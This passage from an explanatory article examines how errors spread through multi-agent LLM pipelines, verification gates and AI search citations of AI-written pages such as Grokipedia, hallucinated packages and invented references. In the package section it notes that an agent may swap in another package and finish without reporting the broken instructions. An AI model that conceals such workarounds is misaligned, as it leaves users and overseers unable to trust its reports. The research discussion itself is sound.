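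Even with the right answers available, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one in 87 of the 266 interventions. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower consistency score to these gaps. The model that gave the scores had no access to the facts either, so it could rate a smooth report with a false number above an accurate report with a missing one.

### The escape-rate formula

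Singh and Pawar call the share of errors that gets past a gate its escape rate. The gates after the researcher, analyst and writer had escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. For a pipeline with n agents and a gate at each handoff, they propose multiplying the rates:

share of errors that survive = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

With four agents, the formula gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, but the measured figure was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to gates that missed a number after an agent had rounded it or written it differently, but the formula has two larger problems.

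The escape rates count all 346 errors at every gate, including those that were no longer in the text. The last column below shows the errors each gate caught as a share of those still present in the output it checked.

| Gate after | Caught, out of all errors | Escape rate | Wrong figures still in the text | Caught, out of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
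| Analyst | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

The gates do get worse along the pipeline, but much less steeply than the escape rates suggest. Most of the errors counted in the 89.3% were no longer there to catch, though Singh and Pawar take the figure to mean that nearly nine in ten errors cannot be recovered once they are part of a narrative.

Multiplying also wrongly assumes that each gate has a fresh chance of catching what the previous one missed. The later gates mostly caught the same errors again, because the analyst often repeated a figure that the first gate had already marked as wrong. The first gate caught about 261 errors and let 85 through. The next two caught only 5 of those 85, so 80 errors, or 23.1% of the total, passed all three gates. That is more than twice the 10.6% that the formula predicts. Only 56 errors remained in the final reports,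 so at least 24 of the 80 dropped out without any gate catching them.

These are correlated errors, mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same items. All three gates ran the same program, so a number in a form the program could not match at the first gate was likely to get past the other two. The correct formula uses, for each gate, the share of errors that escape it among those that escaped all the earlier gates. For the second and third gates together, that share was 80 out of 85, or 94%, and 0.246 × 0.94 gives the observed 23.1%.

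*Maat* (2026), which proposes rule-based checks between agents, makes the same objection to multiplying together the reliabilities of successive agents. It calls the calculation useful only as intuition, because later agents build on earlier output. For example, if one agent invents a discount, a later agent writes a wrong invoice that matches the document containing the discount.

Singh and Pawar's practical advice still holds despite these problems. The first gate provided nearly all the benefit, so a company that can run only one should put it where the figures first leave the source.

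### A chain in which errors became rarer

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues got the more encouraging result in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026). They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

The scoring method split each answer into single claims, compared them with reference facts and used a language model to judge how well supported each claim was. This produced a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

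They also matched the claims in each answer with those in the next one, to see what later agents did with them.

| What happened to the claim | Share of the changes tracked |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still wrong | 21.3% |
| Weakened, so closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct before, then distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Reinterpreted | 1.6% |

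Correction was the most common outcome, and agents made few errors worse. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three answers. The hallucination score can improve while accuracy falls because an agent can lower the score by leaving things out. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, three of them unsupported. If the next agent deletes two of those three, only one claim in eight is unsupported, although the agent has corrected nothing. If it also replaces an exact date with "in the nineteenth century", the answer is less likely to be wrong but also less useful.

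Some of the improvement comes from the order of the models. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and Llama 3 70B must have written all the third answers. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order in a separate test, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338, which is still better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first. Revising earlier answers therefore seems to help, but by about 0.08 or 0.09 rather than the 0.150 in the main result.

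A single model with document retrieval had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352) but the highest factual accuracy of the methods compared (0.815). Retrieval was better than the chain at supplying correct claims but worse at removing doubtful ones.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Without any checks, about 39% of Singh and Pawar's planted errors disappeared by the end. In Jamshidi and colleagues' three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell by about 36%. The first number is based on a count of particular wrong figures and the second on an average over whole answers, but in both experiments, a large share of errors disappeared as agents rewrote each other's text. Singh and Pawar emphasize the errors that remain and become harder to recognize, which Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure.

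The agents also had different information. Singh and Pawar's writer received only the analyst's text, so it could not detect changed figures or missing qualifications. Jamshidi and colleagues' third agent could compare two earlier answers with each other and with the question, and if the answers disagreed, at least one had to be wrong.

But none of the later agents in either experiment had a source document, so the corrections in the second experiment must have come from comparing answers or from what the models had learned in training. That works for photosynthesis, which thousands of textbooks explain the same way, but much less well for one company's costs in one year or an import duty that changed last month. If the first agent in the bicycle example writes that the duty is 6%, a second agent that can read the whole conversation still can't learn about the note at the top of the newspaper's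 page.

The agents' tasks also differed. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents improved an answer to the same question, so a claim about chlorophyll was still about chlorophyll two agents later. Singh and Pawar's agents each turned the text into something else, and a cost became a growth rate and then a story about supply chains.

Neither experiment varied access to information while holding everything else constant. Pitre, Hou and colleagues came closer in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which tested debates where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and try to agree. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the failure rate, nor did giving them explicit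 roles or a hierarchy.

Their results also suggest that agents need to recover from mistakes as well as spot them. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error, and mistakes in reasoning were about as common in successful debates as in failed ones. But agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates, compared with 37% of the successful ones. After agreeing too early, agents were more likely to ignore a correction or a search result. In larger groups, the majority more often overrode an agent that had the right answer.

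These debates were among open-weight models, some of them small, so the percentages won't carry over to a pipeline of stronger ones. But adding more agents is a poor substitute for access to the source, and the effect of retrieval supports the view that access to evidence explains much of the difference between the two pipeline experiments' results.

### How the agents are arranged

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their results without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. In a centralized team, a lead agent divides up the work among the others and checks their results. A hybrid team also has a lead agent, but the other agents exchange some messages directly. The comparison covered 260 combinations of model,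 arrangement and type of task, with the same computing budget for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent | "Error amplification" in the work records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

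The last column estimates how much extra work comes from coordination failures, based on the text that the agents generate along the way. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore does not mean that they give 17 times as many wrong answers. The third column, calculated here from the average completion rates, is the better guide to wrong results. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the amplification figure did not significantly predict a team's performance once they accounted for its other features.

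The kind of task mattered far more than the average differences between teams. On financial analysis, a centralized team completed 63.1% of tasks and a single agent 34.9%, because one agent could read filings while others looked at news and operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents managed 17.0% and a single agent 56.8%. A single agent keeps the whole history of its work, while a team has to condense it into messages.

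A lead agent that reads the others' work seems to prevent some losses. Agents left out something established earlier in the task at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. These omissions probably include details that a summary tends to lose, such as the year a figure refers to. The rate of smaller numerical errors, such as those from rounding or converting units, fell less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% for single agents to 18.3% for centralized teams.

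But a lead agent can also spread an error to everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this in the way that epidemiologists model infections. In each round, an error passes along a link between two agents with probability β, and an agent that has the error recovers from it with probability δ. Errors grow at first if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links). For two agents that exchange messages, ρ is 1. For five agents that all write to one another, it is 4. If β is 10% and δ is 30%, an error tends to die out in the pair, since 0.1 is less than 0.3, but it spreads through the group of five, since 0.4 is more.

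In the experiments behind the model, errors quickly reached almost every agent when messages passed through a central hub, and built up more slowly in decentralized groups. This fits Kim and colleagues' results if a hub's effect depends on whether the lead agent checks messages. Checking makes the whole team more likely to recover from an error, but a hub that only forwards messages can quickly spread the error to everyone.

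### Finding where an error began

Several research groups have sorted failures by cause. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the most widely used scheme. It sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate verification of the result. The models studied range from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7, so its failure percentages describe an earlier generation of agents, but researchers in 2026 still use the categories.

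*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case similar to the Boeing example. The later agents in a forecasting pipeline never checked whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance, and the pipeline then produced a confident probability. In MAST's terms, this is a verification failure.

Different failures are possible when the agents work for different people or companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur if there is no shared history. Other failures arise only because each agent keeps information private. For example, a customer's purchasing agent may be unable to see the notes from which a seller's agent took a delivery date.

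Tracing an error back to its origin is hard even with a complete record. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so nothing may prompt a search. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on 693 records of agent runs, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. In one of these, the agent mislabeled three regions in its first step and passed the labels to code, which did the calculation correctly but returned a wrong result because of the labels.

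The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the step responsible in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The five leading commercial models averaged 11.6% on mistakes in using tools. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of records with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Liu and colleagues had removed the easy cases, where four models already agreed, so a typical failure would be easier to trace.

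When GPT-5 read the record one step at a time and stopped at the first error, it found the right step 42.7% of the time, up from 32.7% when it read the whole record at once. It was no better at telling whether the run had gone wrong at all, and it had to process more than three times as much text. This is modest evidence for checking at each handoff, and unlike Singh and Pawar's comparison, it does not depend on an end check that couldn't correct anything.

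### What a person in the middle would have seen

If an analyst had done the middle steps of the Boeing report by hand, they would have needed the previous year's cost as well as the current one to calculate a growth rate. American annual reports print the years in adjacent columns, so the analyst would probably have had the correct $63.1 billion in view while copying the figure next to it. Revenue is a few lines away, and a cost that doesn't fit with revenue and profit may look odd to someone who regularly reads accounts.

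The writer would have needed a reason for the increase in costs. The obvious place to look is the part of the filing where managers explain the year's results. A writer who looked there might have discovered that costs hadn't risen, which would have been incidental verification.

People in offices check sources less than this comparison suggests. Analysts often work from a colleague's spreadsheet, and a writer on a deadline may never open the filing. Like Singh and Pawar's agents, they then have only the previous person's work to go on. People also miscopy figures, and an agent with access to the filing could look up every number at every step. A handoff that passes on conclusions without their source removes the chance to notice an error, whether it is between people or agents.

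Singh and Pawar's three gates together caught 76.9% of the errors. By the escape-rate formula, three people who each handle the figure would each have to notice roughly 39% of the errors to do as well, because 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 is about 0.23. This assumes that they notice errors independently of one another, and the results for the gates showed that this assumption is unsafe. If each person noticed only 2%, the made-up rate used earlier for casual visitors to a web page, the three together would catch about 6%. Financial analysts should do better, but how much better is unknown.

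None of these studies measured incidental human verification. Singh and Pawar compared pipelines only with other pipelines. The other studies used human readers only to look for mistakes. Cemri and colleagues' experts each spent more than 20 hours on a set of 150 records. Liu and colleagues' annotators had the correct answers and almost always agreed on whether a run had gone wrong, but at first they agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe what had gone wrong in 200 debates that had already failed. We can infer little from such deliberate checking about what someone notices while trying to finish a report.

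*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that a check between two components is useful only if the result reaches someone who can act on it. A human analyst who finds two different cost figures can ask the researcher which one is right. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, text moved in only one direction, so even an agent that identified the $71.2 billion figure as questionable would have had no way to send it back for checking.

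Singh and Pawar's planted errors would be a good starting point for measuring the human contribution. Analysts and writers could do the middle steps on the same 140 questions, some with the filings and others with only the previous person's text. They would not know that any figures were wrong. Agents could do the same work under both conditions. The results would show how much of the loss comes from replacing people and how much from taking away the source.

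## When AI systems cite or act on text written by AI

A wrong figure in a pipeline does limited harm while the final report stays inside one company. Once somebody publishes the report online, any other AI system can retrieve it. If one does, the report becomes a synthetic source, which is a web page or document written wholly or mostly by AI that another AI system retrieves or cites.

### How one mistake becomes two pages

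Suppose the last ferry to an island leaves at 7:40 p.m., but a model writing travel advice for a hotel's website gives the time as 9:40.

1. The hotel publishes the page without anyone reading it.
2. A traveler asks an AI search tool about the last ferry. The tool retrieves the hotel's page, answers "9:40" and links to it.
3. A travel blogger asks the same tool for an itinerary and publishes the result, also unread.
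4. The next person who asks gets an answer that cites both the hotel and the blog.

The mistake now looks better supported than it did at the start, although there is no new evidence for it. Checking the links would not reveal the error, and the answer would pass an audit like the one by Xu and colleagues, because both pages do give 9:40. A blogger writing the itinerary by hand would probably have visited the ferry company's site for the fares, and might have seen the right time there.

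Many mistakes in AI answers are never repeated by another AI system. Most AI answers stay in private conversations, and a search tool may find a reliable source first, such as a ferry company's own timetable. Mistakes spread from one system to another only when people publish AI text they haven't checked, usually on a subject with few good pages.

Journalists know an older version of this problem as circular reporting, in which several outlets repeat one claim and each seems to confirm the others. In 2008, an American student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers picked up the nickname, and the article later cited one of them as evidence for it. That loop took years and involved reporters and editors, any of whom could have wondered where the name came from. AI systems can complete the same loop in a day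 without anyone reading the claim.

Copies also weaken a check that worked in the United Airlines case, when Richard Lehmann searched for another outlet with the story. If software had already rewritten the item for a dozen websites, he might have found a dozen apparent confirmations.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose five sources are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is 20%. Most real cases lie between the two.

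| Separate origins behind the five pages | Chance that all five are wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 20% |

The table understates the difference. Independent sources that get a ferry time wrong will usually give different wrong times, so a reader would notice that they disagree, whereas copies all give the same wrong time.

A reader who mistakes copies of one source for independent sources will be too confident in a claim. If both answers to a yes-or-no question seem equally likely beforehand, one source that is right 80% of the time makes its answer four times as likely as the alternative. Five independent sources that agree raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, but five copies of one source leave them at 4 to 1. The reader will then be almost certain of an answer that has a one in five chance of being false.

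AI systems can also produce the same falsehood without copying each other. Models tend to invent the same names for experts, and two of these, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, have appeared as volcano experts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. A preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw found them in hundreds of separately produced AI documents, according to a 404 Media report excerpted in beSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026). Someone who found Marcus Chen quoted on three unrelated websites might reasonably conclude that he exists.

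### How often AI search tools cite AI-written pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI systems cite AI-written pages in their answers. They took 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment that people had asked AI systems, and entered each one on the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and a detector classified 3,056 of those, or about 16%, as AI-generated.

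The detector, Pangram, is a model trained on a large collection of texts by people and by AI. It detects patterns that are more common in one group than the other and gives each new text a confidence score and a category, from "Unlikely AI" to "Highly Likely AI". Allaham and Diakopoulos counted pages in the two categories that most strongly indicate AI and left out 283 pages that Pangram classed as "Possibly AI".

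They tested Pangram on 200 human-written texts from before ChatGPT and 200 texts they had generated with recent models, and it classified all 400 correctly. They then tested it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text, and it classified about 31% as human. People may have written some of those articles, so the true miss rate could be lower.

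If Pangram missed 31% of the AI-written pages in the main study and made no false alarms, the true share would be about 23%. Pangram made no false alarms in 200 texts, but its false alarm rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, roughly 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages would be human-written, and the share would fall to about 15%. The miss rate is therefore the larger uncertainty, and 16% is more likely to be too low than too high for the pages the researchers could read. The pages they could not read included PDFs, videos and pages that were no longer available.

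Copilot cited AI-generated pages most often, at about 28% of its sources, and ChatGPT least often, at about 7%, with Gemini and Perplexity in between. Some of the paper's percentages for individual tools don't match its counts, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

A page written by AI can be accurate. A doctor might have a model turn notes into an article and then correct every line. Some of the flagged pages were on US government sites, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether any of them were accurate. People also publish falsehoods without help from AI, as Thomas Germain did with the invented hot dog championship. Catching errors depends on whether somebody who knew the subject read the page before publishing it, which the detector's score doesn't measure.

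Readers would have had trouble telling these pages from human-written ones. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for a notice disclosing the use of AI and found none. The pages were also scattered across little-known sites, and 97% were outside the 25 most cited websites. Of the 1,754 websites with at least one flagged page, two-thirds had exactly one. Such pages may have few human visitors who could report an error.

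The website factually.co had 28 flagged pages, among the higher counts. Its homepage describes the site as an AI-powered research tool and accuracy as hard to achieve. An AI search tool that cites the site is therefore citing the output of another AI tool.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

The best-known AI-written source is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's Grok model writes and edits the articles. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, cited Grokipedia nine times when The Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. ChatGPT also cited the site in response to Gizmodo's own queries.

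ChatGPT cited Grokipedia mostly on obscure subjects. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the career of Richard Evans, a British historian. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about media bias against Donald Trump. People are more likely to recognize an error about Trump than one about an Iranian phone company, so errors that ChatGPT repeats from Grokipedia may go unnoticed.

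OpenAI told the Guardian that its model draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints, that it filters out links associated with severe harms, and that ChatGPT shows which sources it used. Some users said Anthropic's Claude had also cited Grokipedia, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Gizmodo. Showing the source helps only the few readers who click the link and know what Grokipedia is.

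In a larger count, Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking search results, found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 responses to 13.6 million prompts, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. That is about 2% of the prompts, compared with about 21% for the English Wikipedia. An analyst at the firm BrightEdge told The Verge that Google's AI Overviews usually cited Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often listed it among the first.

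Law (2026) reports in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that by March 2026 Ahrefs had counted about 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations, but an estimated 1,615 times as many page views from search engines. In proportion to those human visits, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Both counts are estimates from one company's data, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but the imbalance is too large to be a measurement error. Compared with Wikipedia, far fewer people have seen a Grokipedia page and had a chance to notice errors for each AI answer that relies on it.

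An answer that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may not have two independent sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that much of Grokipedia's content is highly derivative of Wikipedia. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and scored how similar they were in meaning. The average score was 0.79, compared with about 0.62 for pairs on different subjects. Articles on the same subject should resemble each other anyway, so the score alone doesn't prove copying. But where Grok copied a sentence from Wikipedia, its appearance in Grokipedia adds no evidence that it is true.

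Grokipedia's additions carry a different risk. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes an analysis in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, also found that the original Grokipedia entry about this work included the false claim that DiResta's team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

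#### Corrections that nobody processed

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia through a form, and for some months Grok typically reached a decision in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grok accepted about three-quarters of the factual corrections. More than half of the contributors suggested only one edit, as a reader might after noticing a mistake while looking for something else.

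Grok stopped accepting or rejecting suggested edits around April 24, 2026. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions in the following three months. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. SpaceX's stock market launch in June was still missing from the company's entry, although several readers had reported it.

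These readers noticed the error and reported it, but nothing changed. Meanwhile, chatbots could keep citing the articles. Ahrefs' count dates from before the freeze, so it doesn't show how many answers used outdated text because of the freeze.

Software appears to read Grokipedia more than people do. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put the site's visits in June 2026 at 6.7 million. Grokipedia's counter showed 83 million views of its Barack Obama article since the site launched nine months earlier. At the June rate, the whole site would have had about 60 million visits in that time. People visited more often just after the launch, but most of the Obama views still probably came from software, unless the counter measures something else.

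*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in a 5,600-word Grokipedia article about himself that was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up. Wikipedia's article on Adair had 700 words and no errors. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name, describing one person who spent 19 years in the minor leagues and then won a Pulitzer Prize for journalism.

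Most readers would find the merged biography odd, but only someone who knew Adair well could have found many of the 32 errors in the other one. Adair also thinks Grokipedia is good at finding details that Wikipedia lacks, and suggests that Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find them.

It is harder to show that these citations have hurt anyone. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*, an entry in its AI incident database, classes them as a hazard because no report described a concrete harm. The entry's text is itself labeled as AI-generated.

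### A software package that did not exist

An agent can act on a false statement as well as repeat it. Programmers often use packages, which are ready-made software downloaded from a public registry. In October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents to a public repository, a shared folder of code. At least two of the files contained instructions to use a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist.

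Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, traced the name to that addition and saw no sign that a person had reviewed it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he explains that a model apparently blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The invented name follows the same conventions as the real ones, so it looks right even to someone who knows the field.

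The instructions then spread to 237 repositories. Most were direct copies of the original, and one person put the files in more than 30 projects. Somebody translated the instructions into Japanese. Eriksen found the package name while searching for packages that instructions mentioned but nobody had published, and registered it on January 14, 2026, before anyone else could publish harmful software under it. A person could have discovered the mistake at several points before that.

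| Point on the way | What would have shown that the package did not exist |
|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | Trying them once, which would have produced an error |
| Adding the 47 files | Looking up the name in the registry |
| Copying the repository | Opening the file and trying its instructions, which copying doesn't require |
| Translating the file | Looking up the name, though a translator can leave it as it is |
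| Changing the line to use a different download tool | Running the changed line |
| Doing the task the file describes | The error message |

Looking up the package name would have been a deliberate check that it existed. A programmer updating old code could have found the mistake without meaning to check, by trying the instruction, seeing the error and looking for the right package. An agent gets the same error, but it may choose another package and finish the job without telling anyone that the file is wrong. Someone who reads only the finished code would not know that the file needed correcting.

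The case of the different download tool is the most surprising, because a person, or possibly an AI model, had edited the line that contained the invented name. Either could have changed the line without running it.

The package registered under the name was empty. Eriksen says unused packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads from automated scanners on the first day and none afterwards. This one kept getting one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions. The download figures don't identify who made the requests, so some may have come from people or scanners.

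The harm was small. Nobody lost data, and none of the 237 repositories was a major project. Eriksen also thinks most people would have approved the download as readily as an agent does. That may be true now that the name leads to a real package, but until January 14 there was nothing to download, so even a careless person who followed the instruction would have seen it fail.

Registering the name made it safe but also removed the error message. The name now appears in the registry, and a search of public code returns hundreds of files that mention it. All of those files trace back to one addition to one repository, so they count as a single source.

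### References to papers nobody wrote

Invented scholarly references can gain the same kind of false confirmation. When a model writes a list of references, it may combine real authors, a real journal and a plausible title into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist. Researchers can measure this better than most AI errors because they can usually find out whether a paper exists if they search enough.

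Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, and three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before journal publication. They searched for each referenced title in two large publication databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works never turn up in such searches, so the researchers used the share of missing titles just before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the excess over that baseline.

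The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, with the last four months projected from the trend. By August, invented references made up about 0.3% of references in the journal articles and 1.9% in SSRN, an archive of mainly social science papers. The method can't identify which individual references are fake. The rise could also include other kinds of bad reference that became more common after 2022, but papers with more signs of AI writing had more missing titles, which supports the explanation that models invented the references.

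Counts at computer science conferences show a similar rise.

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most were from 2025, and half came from the last conference of that year.
- The company GPTZero found invented references in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to Fortune (2026). At least three reviewers had read each paper.
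- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in those for 2026.

These are small shares of all references. The three counts can't be added because they were made with different methods. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* had a real title and conference, but every author listed was wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so they would have counted that reference as genuine.

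Editing and peer review remove few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that cited titles that could not be found to their journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers in the study had only a few bad references among many good ones, so a reviewer who looked up two or three would probably have found nothing wrong.

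#### How an invented paper gains citations

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, was working as a journal editor when a submitted manuscript cited an invented paper, "Education governance and datafication", and named Williamson as one of its authors. In an account quoted in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Williamson describes searching the web and finding the same title with different authors and a different journal, also fake. Williamson then used Google Scholar to trace a growing number of papers that cited it, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026).

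The different versions suggest that at least some of these authors did not copy the reference from one another, since a person who copies a reference usually keeps the authors and journal. Models that build references from common names and phrases could produce the same title separately, much as they produce the name Marcus Chen. Whether the reference is copied or generated separately, the resulting papers seem to confirm one another.

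Google Scholar can make a reference to a nonexistent paper more convincing. As Information Matters explains, it lists works found only in other papers' references, so a researcher who looks up the nonexistent paper's title can find an entry for it, sometimes with a citation count. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Tay also points out that such references existed before language models, so AI isn't responsible for all of them.

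The best available estimate, 146,932, leaves out many of the invented papers that other authors have already repeated, and these are the most likely to mislead the next reader. Some works appear in Google Scholar only as citations, and many of these are real but old or obscure. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore accepted such a title as real if its entry had at least three citations or if three records mentioned it, a test that a paper like the one Tay describes would pass.

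People still find some of these hallucinated references, often because they know something a general reader doesn't. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an automatic Google Scholar notice about a citation in a dental journal and did not recognize the cited work. Cabanac had not set out to check the dental paper. The cited title resembled that of a real preprint by Cabanac, so another reader could easily have accepted it.

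Retraction Watch (2026), a site that reports on problems in research papers, describes a hospital librarian named Waite who found many invented references in a journal article. The author said the list had been a mistake and sent the site a replacement, which contained more nonexistent papers. The author then sent a final list with real references.

People usually discover that a reference is invented when they try to read the paper. A student who needs its method will search for the full text, fail to find it and perhaps ask a librarian. If the student instead asks an AI tool what the paper found, the tool may answer from articles that cite it. Those articles describe the paper's supposed findings, so the answer could link to real articles and still describe research that never took place. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

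### Training on generated text

In all these loops, a system retrieves a false page and uses it, so correcting or deleting the page can stop the error from spreading further. Model collapse arises instead when developers train new models on text that earlier models generated. A 2024 study found that quality falls over successive rounds of such training. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that models first lose rare cases and do worse on minority data, and eventually break down. The severe form depends largely on generated text replacing human text, and later experiments that added generated data to the original human data largely avoided collapse. Developers now deliberately train on selected synthetic data, and new models have continued to improve even as AI text has spread across the web. General collapse has therefore appeared in experiments but not in current models.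 A model could still learn a particular falsehood from its training data. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on papers with invented references may reproduce them, and deleting the original page would not remove what a model had already learned.

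## Human approval and review in agent workflows

Even when agents do most of the work, people usually check some of it. An agent may need permission before it acts, somebody may review the finished product, and an inspector may look at a sample of cases afterwards. These deliberate checks show a person different things than doing the work would.

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop lets an agent prepare cost estimates, and the agent has picked up the old 6% duty.

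| Occasion | What the person sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the duty without an agent | The article, its date and the note about the 14% rate | While the owner needs the figure |
| Permission prompt | A request to edit the budget spreadsheet | Before one action, perhaps dozens of times a day |
| Review of the finished product | An estimate that includes a 6% duty, and perhaps a link | After all the work |
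| Sampling | One estimate in ten, some of them weeks old | Once a month |

Only the person in the first row is likely to see the note without looking for it. The permission prompt doesn't show the problem, because the agent is allowed to edit the spreadsheet whichever rate it enters. An accountant reviewing the estimate could open the link, but an estimate with the wrong duty looks just like one with the right duty. Singh and Pawar's detectors also found fewer errors in finished reports than in the first agent's output.

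The number of items to check also matters. The owner looks up one rate that a budget depends on, while the accountant may have forty estimates to approve in one morning.

### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best data on permission prompts. It analyzed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval.

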